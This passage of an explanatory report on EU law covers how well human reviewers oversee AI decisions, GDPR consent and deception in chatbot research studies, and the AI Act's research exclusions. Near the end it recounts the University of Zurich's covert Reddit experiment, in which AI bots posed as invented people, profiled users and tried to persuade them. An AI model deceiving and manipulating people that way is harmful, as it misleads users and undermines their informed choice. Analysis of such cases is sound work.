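The experiment was limited because participants chose between strangers in a game, for a few euros, and did not investigate a real file. But in interviews afterwards, 13 of them described problems that also exist in real offices. They tended to put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, they rarely learned whether their decisions had turned out well, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override AI. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers such guidance and data on their own performance.

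*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) offers a way to explain these mixed results. Oversight works if the errors are detectable, the overseer can detect them, and the available interventions are effective. A loan officer can detect a wrong income by comparing the application with a payslip, but cannot tell from a single file that the model gives too much weight to postcodes.

### Ben Green's objection and the replies

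In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan surveyed about 40 policies and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms, though they mostly cannot. He argues that such rules can do harm because they legitimise flawed systems. An authority that can point to an official who signs each decision has less need to show that the algorithm works well, and the official may take the blame when it fails.

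Green has since also pointed to working conditions, saying that overseers often have many cases and little time (quoted in Hindi, 2025, in *Green*).

Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify it, produce evidence that the planned human oversight works, and submit both to public review.

Oversight does sometimes work. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* mentions British child welfare experts who corrected wrong advice from an algorithm. But it also reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after being told how the algorithm worked. It proposes compulsory tests of human oversight, which is close to Green's demand for evidence.

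Defenders of the AI Act can also point out that oversight is only one of its safeguards. Article 14 particularly targets risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy, and a system with a human reviewer must still meet those requirements. The EDPS similarly advises institutions not to launch a system that needs frequent human correction to work properly.

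This reply is weaker for the GDPR, because a decision with real human review falls outside Article 22 even if the reviewer is poor at finding errors. A benefits office could therefore avoid Article 22 by adding a conscientious official who hardly changes the results, much as Green describes.

Human review may also have value beyond accuracy. *Better together* connects oversight with accountability, empathy and preventing discrimination. A claimant who has lost their job and their home may reasonably want to explain this to a person and to know who is responsible for the answer. This is a good reason to keep review available on request, but it does not justify trusting an untested system.

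### A thousand loan decisions

Suppose the loan assistant proposes 1,000 decisions and a loan officer reviews each one before it takes effect. Sixty of the proposals are wrong, meaning the bank would have decided differently if it had applied its own lending rules correctly to accurate facts. The officer overturns 20 proposals, 12 of them wrong and 8 right.

| Proposed decision | Officer kept it | Officer overturned it | Total |
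|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 932 | 8 | 940 |
| Wrong | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Total | 980 | 20 | 1,000 |

The officer found one error in five, missing 48, and created 8 new ones, so 56 of the final decisions are wrong. The error rate fell from 6% to 5.6%. Two in five of the officer's changes turned a correct decision into a wrong one. At ten minutes a file, the bank's review took about 167 hours and reduced the number of errors by four.

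The figure a bank is most likely to report, the share of decisions that its staff overturn, shows none of this. Here it is 2%, and it would still be 2% if all 20 overturned proposals had been wrong, leaving 40 errors, or if all 20 had been right, leaving 80.

To find out how well the review works, the bank needs several records, most of which resemble items in the EDPS checklist:

| Record | What it would show here |
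|---|---|
| Each proposal, the final decision, the reviewer and the reasons | The officer overturned 20 of 1,000 proposals |
| A second check of every overturned proposal | 12 changes were right and 8 were wrong |
| A second check of a random sample of the proposals the officer kept | About 5% were wrong, which suggests roughly 48 in total |
| Invented applications with known errors, mixed in with the real ones | The officer catches about one error in five |

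The person doing the second check should not see the assistant's proposal or the officer's decision, because either could influence them. The sample must include both approvals and refusals. Repayment records can't replace the second check because they cover only people who received a loan, so they can't be used to identify people the bank wrongly refused.

A small sample gives only a rough estimate of the total number of errors. If the bank rechecks 98 of the 980 proposals the officer kept, it should expect to find about five errors. Most samples of that size would contain between three and seven, so the estimated total would usually fall between 30 and 70. The bank can get a more precise estimate by checking more files or combining results from several months.

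It should also compare the results for different groups of applicants. Even eight wrong changes out of 1,000 would be harmful if all eight turned approvals into refusals for applicants of the same nationality. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, participants' own preferences influenced whom they chose, so this is a realistic concern.

Complying with the AI Act will not by itself produce all these records. Article 26 requires deployers to keep a high-risk system's automatically generated logs for at least six months, and banks must keep them with their other financial-services documentation. Those logs may contain the score and the proposal but not the officer's reasons, and six months leaves little time for repayment problems to appear. The bank therefore has to decide before launch what else to record and how long it can justify keeping that information under the GDPR.

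## Consent and data protection in studies with human participants

Suppose a public university wants to know whether people trust health advice less when they know it comes from a machine. It pays 400 adults €12 each to describe a real health worry to a chatbot and say whether they would follow its advice. Half learn at the start that the chatbot is AI, and the other half learn this only in a debriefing at the end.

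The GDPR applies because the university collects personal data, much of it about health. But its rules are more flexible for research than for the loan assistant. Researchers may keep data for longer, reuse data collected for another purpose and sometimes refuse requests to delete it. In return, Article 89 requires researchers to protect participants with suitable safeguards.

The most detailed guidance is the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), a consultation version dated 15 April. The consultation closed on 25 June (EDPB press release, 2026), but the EDPB does not appear to have published a final version yet.

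The university is the controller, and its researchers usually aren't because they act under its authority. A foundation that only funds the study isn't a controller either. A panel company that recruits participants and runs the survey on the university's instructions is a processor. A chatbot company that helps write the research protocol may become a joint controller even if it never sees any of the chats.

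### What counts as scientific research

The EDPB presumes that an activity is scientific research if it has six factors. An organisation whose activity lacks any of them has to justify why it still counts as scientific research. The table compares the university's study with one of the EDPB's examples, a retailer that analyses its online customers' purchases and visits to plan its marketing.

| Factor | University's study | Retailer's analysis |
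|---|---|---|
| Methodical and systematic approach | Tests a hypothesis under a written plan | May be systematic |
| Ethical standards | An ethics committee reviews the plan | No independent review |
| Verifiability and transparency | Publishes its methods and results | Shares its results with nobody |
| Autonomy and independence | Qualified researchers choose the questions and may publish any result | Marketing staff work for the company's own ends |
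| Aim of adding to society's knowledge and wellbeing | Helps people to use health advice safely | Only wants to sell more |
| Potential to contribute something new | Tests an open question about trust | Has no apparent scientific value |

The retailer's analysis could arguably meet the first factor, but the EDPB concludes that it does not qualify as research. A profit motive alone does not disqualify a study. For example, the EDPB accepts as research a study of bias in generative AI that a start-up conducts with a university, submits to ethical review and publishes, even though the start-up may also use the results commercially.

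Chatbot experiments at many companies will be harder to classify. If the company behind a symptom checker shows users two versions of an answer and keeps the one that brings more of them back, it is developing a product. The same comparison could be research if qualified people planned it, an ethics committee reviewed it and the company published the results whatever they were.

### Choosing a legal basis

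The university can consider three legal bases, and its choice affects what happens when someone wants to leave the study.

| | Consent | Public interest | Legitimate interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Any organisation whose participants are free to refuse | Public or private bodies whose research is covered by EU or national law | Mainly private bodies; public authorities can't use it for their official tasks |
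| Main task | Make a valid request and keep proof of the answer | Identify the law and show that the data are necessary | Weigh the research against participants' interests, in writing |
| If a participant wants their data out | Stop using the data and normally delete them | Consider the objection; refusal is possible if a task in the public interest requires the data | The same, if the research also serves a public interest |
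| Extra condition for health data | The consent must be explicit | An exception in Article 9 | An exception in Article 9 |

Public interest is often the most natural legal basis for a public university. A law that gives the university a general power to do research in a field can be enough, even if it does not describe the study. The EDPB's examples include Finland's data protection act and Sweden's law on higher education.

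A private institute without such a law can consider legitimate interests as its legal basis. The EDPB lets it give genuine research considerable weight in the balancing test, but the institute must still weigh any risks to participants that remain after its safeguards. The research guidelines cite only the 2024 draft of the guidelines on legitimate interests, so a careful institute will also check the EDPB's final version.

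Because the study uses health data, the university also needs an exception under Article 9 of the GDPR with either of these two bases, usually a national law that permits research with sensitive data. If no such law covers the study, the university will generally have to ask for explicit consent.

### Two kinds of consent on one form

Participation consent is a person's agreement to take part in the study. Research ethics and clinical trial law usually require it to protect people's dignity and integrity. GDPR consent is agreement to the use of personal data, and the university needs it only if it has chosen consent as its legal basis. Agreeing to talk to a chatbot for 40 minutes is not explicit consent to the use of one's health data.

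The EDPB allows both requests on one form if people can clearly tell them apart. It even considers a single form preferable for many studies because it keeps the information short. For particularly complex or sensitive data, a separate form may be necessary. For the chatbot study, a single form could contain two empty boxes:

> **Taking part**
> ☐ I agree to take part in this study. I can stop at any time without giving a reason, and I will still receive €12.
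>
> **Your health data**
> ☐ I agree that Example University may use what I write about my health to study how people respond to health advice in online chats. I can withdraw this agreement at any time.

If the university relies on public interest instead, it should keep the first box and replace the second with a notice that names its legal basis. As an extra safeguard, it may also ask participants to agree to the use of their data. The EDPB warns that a controller that asks must respect the answer, even though consent is not its legal basis. A university that doesn't intend to delete data on request should therefore not include a box suggesting that it will.

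### Pressure and payment

Consent under the GDPR must be freely given, which the EDPB says may be doubtful for prisoners, pupils and unemployed people. If there is any doubt, it advises researchers to choose another legal basis. The same problem arises when lecturers recruit their own students, who may worry about their marks. Patients can usually consent freely, unless their illness seriously affects their ability to decide.

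In one of the EDPB's examples, an institute studies how public authorities treat people with a neurological disease. It asks a patients' organisation for advice and excludes those who are too ill to consent. This protects them from being asked for consent they cannot validly give, but it removes the people who may have the worst experiences with the authorities. Where national law offers another legal basis, with strong safeguards, the institute might get a more accurate result by including them.

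Payment alone does not make consent invalid. The EDPB asks whether the payment influences the person's choice. Compensation for lost earnings is normally harmless, but a payment that makes up a significant part of someone's regular income is more likely to be a problem. A €12 payment is about 0.6% of a monthly income of €1,900. It could matter more to someone who has no income or lives largely on paid surveys.

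The university should also pay people who leave early or withdraw their data after the debriefing. If doing so meant losing the €12, their consent would be less free. The simplest way to describe the money is as payment for their time.

### Consent to research that nobody has planned yet

The university would like to archive the chats for later projects that it cannot describe yet, but GDPR consent normally has to be specific. The EDPB accepts two solutions.

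**Broad consent** covers an area of research. Oncology or the sociology of crime would be specific enough, but "scientific research" would not. The university could ask for consent to future research on health communication. Before each new project, it would have to check that the project falls within this area and that participants could reasonably expect it.

Because people give broad consent without knowing the details, the university has to give them more control later. It should publish information about each project and let participants subscribe to updates. It should also consider a time limit and an independent body to review new projects, which could include a participant representative. In one of the EDPB's examples, a chain of fitness studios asks members for broad consent to research in sports medicine. Membership does not depend on the answer, and the chain asks again every three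 years.

**Dynamic consent** means asking participants for consent again for each project, or each stage of a project, once its purpose is known. If the university wanted to link the archived chats to participants' medical records, it would be wise to ask again first, because few people who signed up for a 40-minute chat would expect such a link.

Dynamic consent gives participants more control, but researchers depend on their replies. If 60% of the 400 agree, the new project has 240 participants, who may differ from the people who did not answer. The EDPB recommends this method mainly for long studies with regular contact between researchers and participants. For a single session with strangers, broad consent with good safeguards seems more practical. Researchers can also combine the two, using broad consent for ordinary projects and asking again for unexpected ones.

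The university should wait until after the debriefing to ask the 400 participants about the archive. By then they all know that they were talking to AI, so they won't be misled about what they wrote and to whom when they decide about future research.

### What the university may hold back at the start

The GDPR's exception for deception studies covers some data, but not what participants themselves type into a chat. Researchers sometimes assume that the exception is general.

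| | Article 13 | Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | Data collected from the participant | Data from another source, and new data that researchers derive |
| In the study | Chats and questionnaire answers | A score for how far each person trusted the chatbot |
| When to inform | At the time of collection | Within a month at the latest, sometimes sooner |
| Exceptions | Only what the person already knows | Also where informing people is impossible, takes disproportionate effort or would seriously impair the research, and in some cases of legal disclosure or secrecy |

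The EDPB discusses "covert research" under Article 14(5)(b). In its example, researchers examine reports that teachers, medical staff and police officers have made about suspected child abuse. If the researchers told the suspected parents, the parents would object and the research would fail. Article 14 applies because the researchers get their data from the reports. The EDPB still wants strict necessity, safeguards such as ethical review, and for the researchers either to publish information about the study or to inform the parents individually once this would no longer do damage.

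The university cannot rely on this exception for the chats, even if it observed people secretly. In December 2025, the CJEU applied Article 13 to footage from ticket inspectors' body cameras in Stockholm, although the passengers had not actively provided their data.

All 400 participants must therefore receive the full Article 13 notice before they start typing. The university cannot postpone any part of the notice, even if that part might influence the results.

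But Article 13 does not expressly require the university to reveal its hypothesis, which group a participant is in, or whether a person or a machine will answer. This leaves some room for a deception study, although the EDPB does not discuss this situation and a regulator could object on three grounds.

The university must tell participants the study's true purpose. It could say "to study how people respond to health advice in online chats", which is true and reasonably specific, but not "to test a new messaging service", which would be false. It must also tell participants who receives their data, and naming a well-known AI company would reveal that the chat uses AI. The GDPR allows controllers to give categories of recipients instead, such as "a company that hosts the chat for us", but regulators generally prefer names. The university could avoid this problem by running the model on its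 own computers.

The third ground is the most serious. The GDPR requires fairness and transparency as well as a complete notice, and someone who thinks they are writing to a nurse may reveal more than they would tell a machine. If the university relies on explicit consent, a regulator could say that the consent was not properly informed. The university could answer that the EDPB's general guidance on consent lists the minimum people must know, including the controller, the purpose and the type of data, and that this list does not include whether they are chatting with a person or a machine. The outcome is uncertain, but it would probably be worse for a university that had presented the machine as a doctor than for one that had not said what it was.

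A notice for the 200 could include this passage:

> "We can't explain every detail of the study in advance, because this could affect your answers. We will explain everything at the end. You can then ask us to delete your data, and you will still receive €12."

Psychologists use the term authorised deception for studies in which people agree to take part knowing that the researchers are withholding something. This may make some participants suspicious and so weaken the experiment slightly, but it greatly strengthens the university's claim to have treated them fairly. The university must also check the AI Act, which has its own rule on telling people about AI.

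The trust score is easier to handle. The researchers derive it from the chats, so it falls under Article 14 of the GDPR, and the university would normally have up to a month to tell participants about it. If the debriefing takes place on the same day, the university does not need an exception.

### The debriefing

As soon as the session ends, the university should tell the 200 participants that they were talking to an AI system, explain why it did not say so earlier and describe the trust score. It should also correct any dangerous advice. A participant with chest pain who has just read that it is probably heartburn needs to hear the correction before leaving, and a good protocol would require stopping such a session at once.

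Participants should then decide whether the university may keep their data. If explicit consent is the legal basis, new consent makes later analysis easier to justify legally, because participants now know what they are agreeing to. But consent must come before processing, so if the original consent was invalid, the university collected the chats unlawfully, and the new consent does not change that.

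When a study withholds information from participants, the university has a strong reason to rely on public interest and a national research law rather than consent, because the consent would be deliberately incomplete. If neither national nor EU law allows this for health data, the researchers could use invented symptoms instead of real ones. The study would be somewhat less realistic, but this would remove most of the legal difficulty.

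### When a participant wants to leave

Participants can withdraw their consent to take part in a study at any time, and the university must then stop involving them. What happens to the data it already has depends on the legal basis for processing it.

If the basis is consent, the usual rules on withdrawal apply, though the university may anonymise the data instead of deleting them. If the basis is public interest or legitimate interests, the participant can object to the use of the data on grounds relating to their situation. The university may refuse if it needs the data for a task in the public interest, but the EDPB interprets this exception strictly.

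The right to erasure also has an exception for research, but it applies only if deletion would probably make the research impossible or seriously impair it. Deleting one person's data from a study of 400 removes 0.25% of the sample, so the university could rarely rely on the exception. It would have a better case in a study of 12 people with a rare disease, or in one that follows trends over many years.

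Suppose that after the debriefing, 70 of the 200 participants ask the university to delete their data. They may be the people who trusted the chatbot most and feel most foolish, in which case the study would underestimate trust without them. The university might then have a good argument for keeping their data. But it promised deletion in its notice, so it should keep that promise and report how many people had their data deleted and how this could have affected the result.

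Once the university has anonymised the data, it can no longer find a particular person's answers. It has to tell participants this beforehand, preferably with a date, such as "You can ask us to delete your data until 30 June."

### Reusing a consumer tool's logs

A company that runs a health app may already have 50,000 real conversations, which researchers would often find more useful than 400 artificial ones. Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR presumes that research is compatible with the purpose for which the company collected the data, so the company can skip the usual compatibility test. It cannot skip the rest of the law:

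- The project must be genuine research. Using the logs to find out which users might buy a subscription would fail, as the retailer's analysis did.
- The company needs a suitable legal basis. The EDPB says it can often keep the original one if that was public interest or legitimate interests, but consent to one use may not extend to another.
- Health data again need an exception under Article 9. Users who gave explicit consent to receive advice have not consented to research.
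- The company must tell users before the research begins, early enough for them to object or withdraw.

According to the EDPB, a controller that expects to use data for research should not knowingly delete the contact details, such as email addresses, that it will need to meet its duty to inform people. If it legitimately has no contact details, it should make reasonable efforts to find them or publish the information where users are likely to see it.

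If the company gives the logs to the university for the university's own study, Article 14 of the GDPR applies to the university because it did not collect the data from the users themselves. The university may be excused from writing to each user, for example if there are very many users and their addresses are out of date. The EDPB also mentions data more than ten years old. But if the company can easily send a message through the app, the university will struggle to show that the effort is disproportionate. The sensible solution is for the company to send one message that covers both organisations.

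The presumption of compatibility does not cover the reuse of research data for other purposes. If the chatbot's developer wants to use the 400 research chats to improve its product, that use has to pass the ordinary compatibility test and have a legal basis. Participants who agreed to help a university research trust would have good reason to object.

### Safeguards from recruitment to archive

Article 89 of the GDPR requires researchers to use anonymous data if they can answer their research question that way. If they can't, they should pseudonymise the data by replacing names with codes and keeping the key separate. They may work with names only where strictly necessary.

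For the chatbot study, the panel company could keep the names and pay the €12, while the researchers see only a number from 1 to 400 for each participant. The university would still hold personal data, so it must not call the study "anonymous". The EDPB warns against giving participants the impression that it is.

Free text is difficult to anonymise because participants can identify themselves without giving a name, for example by writing that they are the only dentist in a named village and have just had a kidney transplant. The researchers should ask participants to leave out such details and then check the chats for them. It may be enough to archive the ratings and trust scores publicly and give other researchers access to the full chats only on a secure system that prevents downloads.

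Whether an archived file is anonymous may depend on who has it. Chatzitheodorou's *It's all 'relative'* explains that under the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), the same data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another, depending on the means each is reasonably likely to use to identify people. A foreign university with no key and no other way to identify the participants might therefore receive anonymous data, while the university that holds the key still has to comply with the GDPR. Comments on the draft closed on 30 October.

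The other safeguards depend on the risk. For this study, they might include:

- approval from an ethics committee that has seen the deception and the debriefing;
- contracts that forbid other researchers to identify participants or pass on the data;
- a promise that no insurer, employer or doctor will receive anyone's answers;
- a storage period, set before the study begins, and regular checks on whether the university still needs the data.

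The university may keep the data for as long as others need them to verify the results. It may also keep them for future projects, but the possibility that they will be useful is not enough, and it has to name at least an area of research and have a reasonable idea of how it would use them.

### Why the same study can need different paperwork in two countries

The GDPR leaves much of research law to the member states. They decide which bodies may rely on public interest, whether researchers may use health data without consent and what extra conditions apply to health, genetic and biometric data. The EDPB lists examples of such laws but has not assessed whether they comply with the GDPR.

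Germany's Federal Data Protection Act allows research with health data without consent if the data are necessary for the research and the researcher's interests substantially outweigh the participant's. Sweden requires ethical approval for research with sensitive data. Denmark permits the use of such data for studies of significant importance to society, but not their later use for other purposes. A university that recruits participants in both Germany and Sweden may therefore need to satisfy two sets of conditions, and the GDPR has no clear rule on which country's research law applies.

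Article 89(2) of the GDPR allows national law to limit participants' rights to access their data, correct it, restrict how it is used, and object to its use. It doesn't cover the duty to inform people under Article 13, so a member state can't use it to exempt deception studies from that duty. The member state would have to use Article 23, which permits restrictions only for certain important public aims and under strict conditions.

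CIPL (2026), a data policy think tank, complained in its response to the consultation of "persistent fragmentation in national interpretation". The EDPB's guidelines can make authorities interpret the GDPR more consistently but cannot remove differences that legislators chose to allow. Researchers who work across borders should consult a data protection officer in each country before writing the consent form.

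### What the GDPR Omnibus proposal would change

The Commission's proposal would add a definition of scientific research to the GDPR. Wyber (2026) points out in *What Counts as Scientific Research?* that no EU law currently has one in its binding provisions, so the GDPR definition might later carry over to copyright law and the planned European Research Area Act.

The Commission's definition covers research that can also support innovation. The work would have to add to knowledge or apply it in new ways, aim to benefit society and follow ethical standards, and it could also serve commercial interests. The definition leaves out independence, a systematic method and verifiable results, which are among the EDPB's six factors. A company could therefore more easily present an internal product test as research, particularly if nobody outside the company had to see the results.

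The Council first removed the definition, and EDRi welcomed the deletion in March. But several member states wanted a common definition, so the presidency drafted a new one in April. According to the Council of the EU's explanatory note *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), this version draws on the EDPB's guidelines and includes independence, a systematic method, transparency and verifiable results. The same text would confirm that researchers who reuse data need no separate compatibility test.

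The member states agreed on their mandate in October, after further drafts. Science Europe's *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus*, published on 27 November, welcomes the progress in that mandate but asks for more changes. The association, which represents research funders and research organisations, wants the law to define research by its methods, not by the innovation it might produce. Otherwise, it could be unclear whether basic research counts, or a study that repeats an earlier experiment to check the result.

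The Commission also wants to change the duty to inform participants. A new paragraph in Article 13 would excuse researchers from giving the notice if doing so would be impossible, take disproportionate effort or seriously impair the research. They would have to protect participants in other ways, for instance by publishing the information. This exception now exists only in Article 14, which covers data that is not collected directly from the people concerned.

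For the chatbot study, the change would remove much of the uncertainty about the 200. The university could argue that a full notice would ruin the experiment, rely on its ethics committee and explain everything in the debriefing. There is a reasonable case for this, because psychologists have long run such studies under ethical review, and the harm a delayed notice would do depends little on where the data came from.

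Combined with a loose definition of research, the exception could let a company experiment on its users without telling them individually, by calling the experiment scientific research. The exception would be much safer with the Council's April definition, which requires independence and verifiable results, and safer still if the law also required prompt debriefing.

The main changes discussed in the April note do not include the new exception. The Council's final wording is in the October mandate. Until a new law applies, researchers who collect data directly from participants must give them the full Article 13 notice at the start.

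## When the AI Act applies to a research study

A university might let 200 of the 400 participants in a study discuss their health with a chatbot before telling them that it is AI. The GDPR may allow this within limits, but Article 50(1) of the AI Act normally requires the chatbot's provider to tell them this at the start. Whether the university has to do so depends on two exclusions for research.

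### What the two exclusions cover

Under Article 2(6), the AI Act does not apply to AI systems and models that are developed specifically for scientific research and put into service only for that purpose, or to their output. This exclusion covers the whole Act, including the bans in Article 5. The GDPR, other laws and research ethics still apply.

Article 2(8) excludes from the AI Act research, testing and development that take place before a system reaches the market or enters service. A company can therefore work on a product in-house before the product has to comply. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

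A university may be putting its chatbot into service even if it does not supply it to anybody else, because the Act's definition includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union". *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) argues that this can cover systems that a developer uses only internally. On this reading, Article 2(8) exempts the university while it builds the chatbot, but once participants start using it, the university needs the exemption in Article 2(6).

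Wernick and Meding (2025) warn in *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* that the research exemption in Article 2(6) is narrower than many researchers assume. It mentions putting a system into service but not placing it on the market. Researchers who upload a model for others to download, or offer a demo on a website, may therefore lose the exemption. Offering the system for free does not necessarily prevent this, because the Act's definition of making a system available on the market includes free supply.

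The university could reasonably reply that the same definition requires "a commercial activity", and that publishing a chatbot so that others can check the study's results may not be one. An open-source licence would not remove the duty. The university can avoid the dispute by adding a notice to the public version, since it no longer needs to hide anything once the study is over.

Wernick and Meding also point out that researchers who work with companies may find it hard to foresee when science turns into product development. If the university's partner plans to sell the chatbot, research is probably not the chatbot's only purpose.

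### The Commission's example

The Article 50 Guidelines contain an example close to the university's study. In it, researchers develop a conversational system to test whether people can distinguish AI from humans in spoken conversation. The European Commission accepts that the researchers need not tell participants that they are dealing with AI or add machine-readable marks to the output. A notice would reveal the answer that participants are supposed to work out.

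The example is broader than the wording of Article 2(6) because it also covers researchers who place the system on the market. This helps with the problem Wernick and Meding describe, but a court could still follow the narrower wording.

The transparency duties apply if the researchers also put the same system into service for another purpose. Suppose the student health service starts using the university's chatbot halfway through the study. The university must then tell the students using the service that the chatbot is AI. Whether it must also tell the remaining study participants is less clear. On a strict reading it must, because research is no longer the system's sole purpose. The university could avoid this problem by finishing the study first or building a separate version for the health service, though a regulator might still question whether two nearly identical versions are separate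 systems.

### Four versions of the 400-person study

The university's duties depend on where the chatbot comes from. In the fourth version, a company runs the study instead.

| Version | Provider | Does Article 2(6) apply? | Must the provider tell the 200 at the start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that the university builds for the study | University | Yes | No |
| Commercial chatbot, used as sold | The company that sells it | No | Yes |
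| Commercial model inside the university's own chatbot | University, for the chatbot | Probably | Probably not |
| Company trial on its own customers | The company | No | Yes, unless the AI is obvious |

**The purpose-built chatbot** is the simplest case. The university trains the chatbot, runs it on its own computers and switches it off after the last session. Article 2(6) excludes the chatbot from the Act, so the university can wait until the debriefing to tell participants that the chatbot is AI.

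**The commercial chatbot** stays under the Act because its developer made it for general use. Under Recital 25, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Act still applies to AI systems that researchers use but that were not developed solely for research. The developer must design the chatbot to tell users that it is AI. The university is a deployer, so it has no duty of its own under Article 50(1), but it must support the AI literacy of the staff who run the study. If the chatbot works as it should, all 400 participants will learn that it is AI, and the experiment will have no uninformed group.

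The Act does not state clearly whether the university becomes a provider if the researchers cover the banner or instruct the chatbot to pose as a person. Doing so could breach the university's contract with the company, and a regulator would have good reason to object that the university had disabled a safeguard the law requires.

Probably the most common arrangement is for a university to pay for access to a company's large model, write instructions for it and offer it through a chat window under the university's own name. Wernick and Meding explain that a model combined with a user interface becomes an AI system. The university can therefore argue that it has developed a new system specifically for research, even though the company developed the model for general use. The company keeps its own duties for the model.

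The less the university builds, the weaker the argument becomes. If it takes a finished chatbot and changes only the name and logo, it has hardly developed anything. The guidelines give the example of a company that modifies a system with new training data and becomes its provider, but they don't say how much work is enough for Article 2(6). A university in this position should record what it built and why the study needed it.

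Neither exclusion covers the company trial if the chatbot is already on the market. For example, a company might hide the notice from 200 customers of its health app to see whether they follow more of the chatbot's advice. Article 2(6) does not apply because the company developed the app as a product, and Article 2(8) stopped applying when the app launched. Publishing the results in a journal would not change this.

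If the company tries out an unreleased chatbot on customers, it is testing in real-world conditions, which the exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover. The Act has a special procedure for such tests, but only for high-risk systems. It provides for real-world tests of other chatbots only in a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which an authority supervises the development and testing of new systems. According to Cooley, member states have until 2 August 2027 to have one running. How the Act treats a test of an ordinary chatbot outside a sandbox is unclear, so the company should give the notice.

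### Testing a high-risk system on real people

Articles 60 and 61 let a provider test a high-risk system on real people before it meets all the high-risk requirements. Suppose the bank wants to try the loan assistant's new scoring system on 500 real applicants before launch. Under the amended text, which Osborne Clarke reproduces, it must do the following before it starts:

- write a testing plan that sets out the aims, methods, place, participants, duration and monitoring;
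- submit the plan to the market surveillance authority and obtain approval, which it can assume after 30 days without an answer, unless national law rules this out;
- register the test in the EU database;
- obtain each applicant's informed consent, record it with the date and give the applicant a copy.

The test may last only as long as necessary, up to six months. The bank can extend it by up to six more months if it notifies the authority beforehand and explains why. Qualified staff must oversee the test, and the bank must protect participants who are vulnerable because of their age or a disability. It must report serious incidents, and stop or suspend the test if it cannot deal with them immediately. The authority can inspect the test without warning. The authority's approval does not protect the bank from claims for damage.

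Under Article 61, the bank must tell applicants the nature and aims of the test, any inconvenience it may cause, how long they will take part and whom to contact. It must also tell them that they can refuse, withdraw and ask the bank to reverse or disregard the result. Article 3(59) requires the bank to inform them of everything relevant to their decision to take part. This leaves very little room for deception. The only exception to consent is for law enforcement tests that would be impossible if consent were sought, and even these must not harm the people concerned.

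Applicants can withdraw at any time without giving a reason or suffering a disadvantage. They can also ask for the immediate and permanent deletion of their personal data. Unlike the GDPR's rules on research, Article 60 has no exception for data that the bank wants to keep for its analysis. What the bank did before the withdrawal remains valid.

The bank must be able to reverse or disregard whatever the system decides. If the test system refuses someone whom the bank's usual process would have accepted, an employee can still grant the loan. Reversal is much harder with a symptom checker, because nobody can reverse the advice after a person with chest pain has stayed at home all night. The company would therefore need a clinician to check urgent cases before the advice reached the user.

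A company that tests a high-risk product must therefore be more open with participants than a university that builds a similar system solely for research. The difference is defensible if the university's ethics committee reviews the study properly, because Article 2(6) removes the need for the authority's approval and requires no other check in its place.

### Whether Articles 60 and 61 apply yet

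The two articles have applied since 2 August 2026. They are in Chapter VI, which the European Parliament and Council did not postpone.

The doubt about the right to explanation in Article 86 arises here too. Until the high-risk rules start in December 2027, a bank could argue that it has no high-risk system to test.

The question has limited practical importance because the procedure mainly benefits companies that would otherwise have to meet the high-risk requirements before testing a system on the public. The bank does not have to meet them yet, so it could put the scoring system into service, though it would still have to comply with the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. A cautious bank might follow Articles 60 and 61 anyway, particularly if its test will run past the deadline.

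The AI Omnibus also extended Article 60, which originally covered only Annex III systems, to products under the safety laws in Section A of Annex I, including medical devices. For products in Section B, such as machinery, a new Article 60a lets each member state decide whether to allow real-world tests.

### Studies of medical devices

Neither Article 60 nor the research exclusion in Article 2(6) changes the existing rules on testing medical devices. Under the Medical Devices Regulation, a study on people that assesses a device's safety or performance is a clinical investigation. It generally needs ethical review and informed consent, and often an application to the national authority. Member states set some of the rules for academic studies that are not meant to support a device's certification.

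The university's study measures how much people trust a chatbot, so it may not be a clinical investigation. If the researchers also compared the chatbot's advice with a doctor's diagnosis, they would be assessing its performance. Before recruiting anyone, they should then ask the national authority whether the chatbot counts as a medical device and which procedure applies.

### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

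On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it and mark the replies that change their mind. According to Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used AI there between November 2024 and March 2025 to find out whether it could change people's views in real discussions.

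404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported that the researchers' bots posted more than a thousand comments. Some bots used invented identities, including a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, another model first estimated the user's age, gender, ethnicity and politics from earlier posts.

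iAfrica reports that the researchers' instructions told the AI that users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data, which was untrue. In a draft of their findings, the researchers wrote that the AI's comments were three to six times as persuasive as people's, judging by how often users marked their view as changed. They added that users never raised the concern that AI might have written the comments.

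A university spokeswoman told The Washington Post (2025) that the experiment was one of four studies in a project on using AI to reduce political polarisation. An ethics committee had reviewed the plan, warned that this study would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its advice was not legally binding, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) found that the researchers did not follow the recommendations.

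The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended, and told users on 26 April 2025. They complained to the university, which at first stood by its approval of the study. Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands against the researchers. The principal investigator received a formal warning, the university promised stricter ethical review, and the researchers decided not to publish their results.

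### How EU law would treat the experiment

Switzerland is outside the EU, and the experiment ended more than a year before Article 50 began to apply. The European Commission lists social media bots among the systems that must be identified to users as AI, so a team repeating the experiment today with users in the EU would have to identify its bots. This applies to teams outside the EU too, unless use of the bots' output in the EU is incidental or unforeseeable.

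Article 2(6) might still exempt the team. If the team built the bots around commercial models and used them only for the experiment, it would be in a similar position to the university with its own chat window. The AI Act might then not require it to tell anyone that the comments came from AI.

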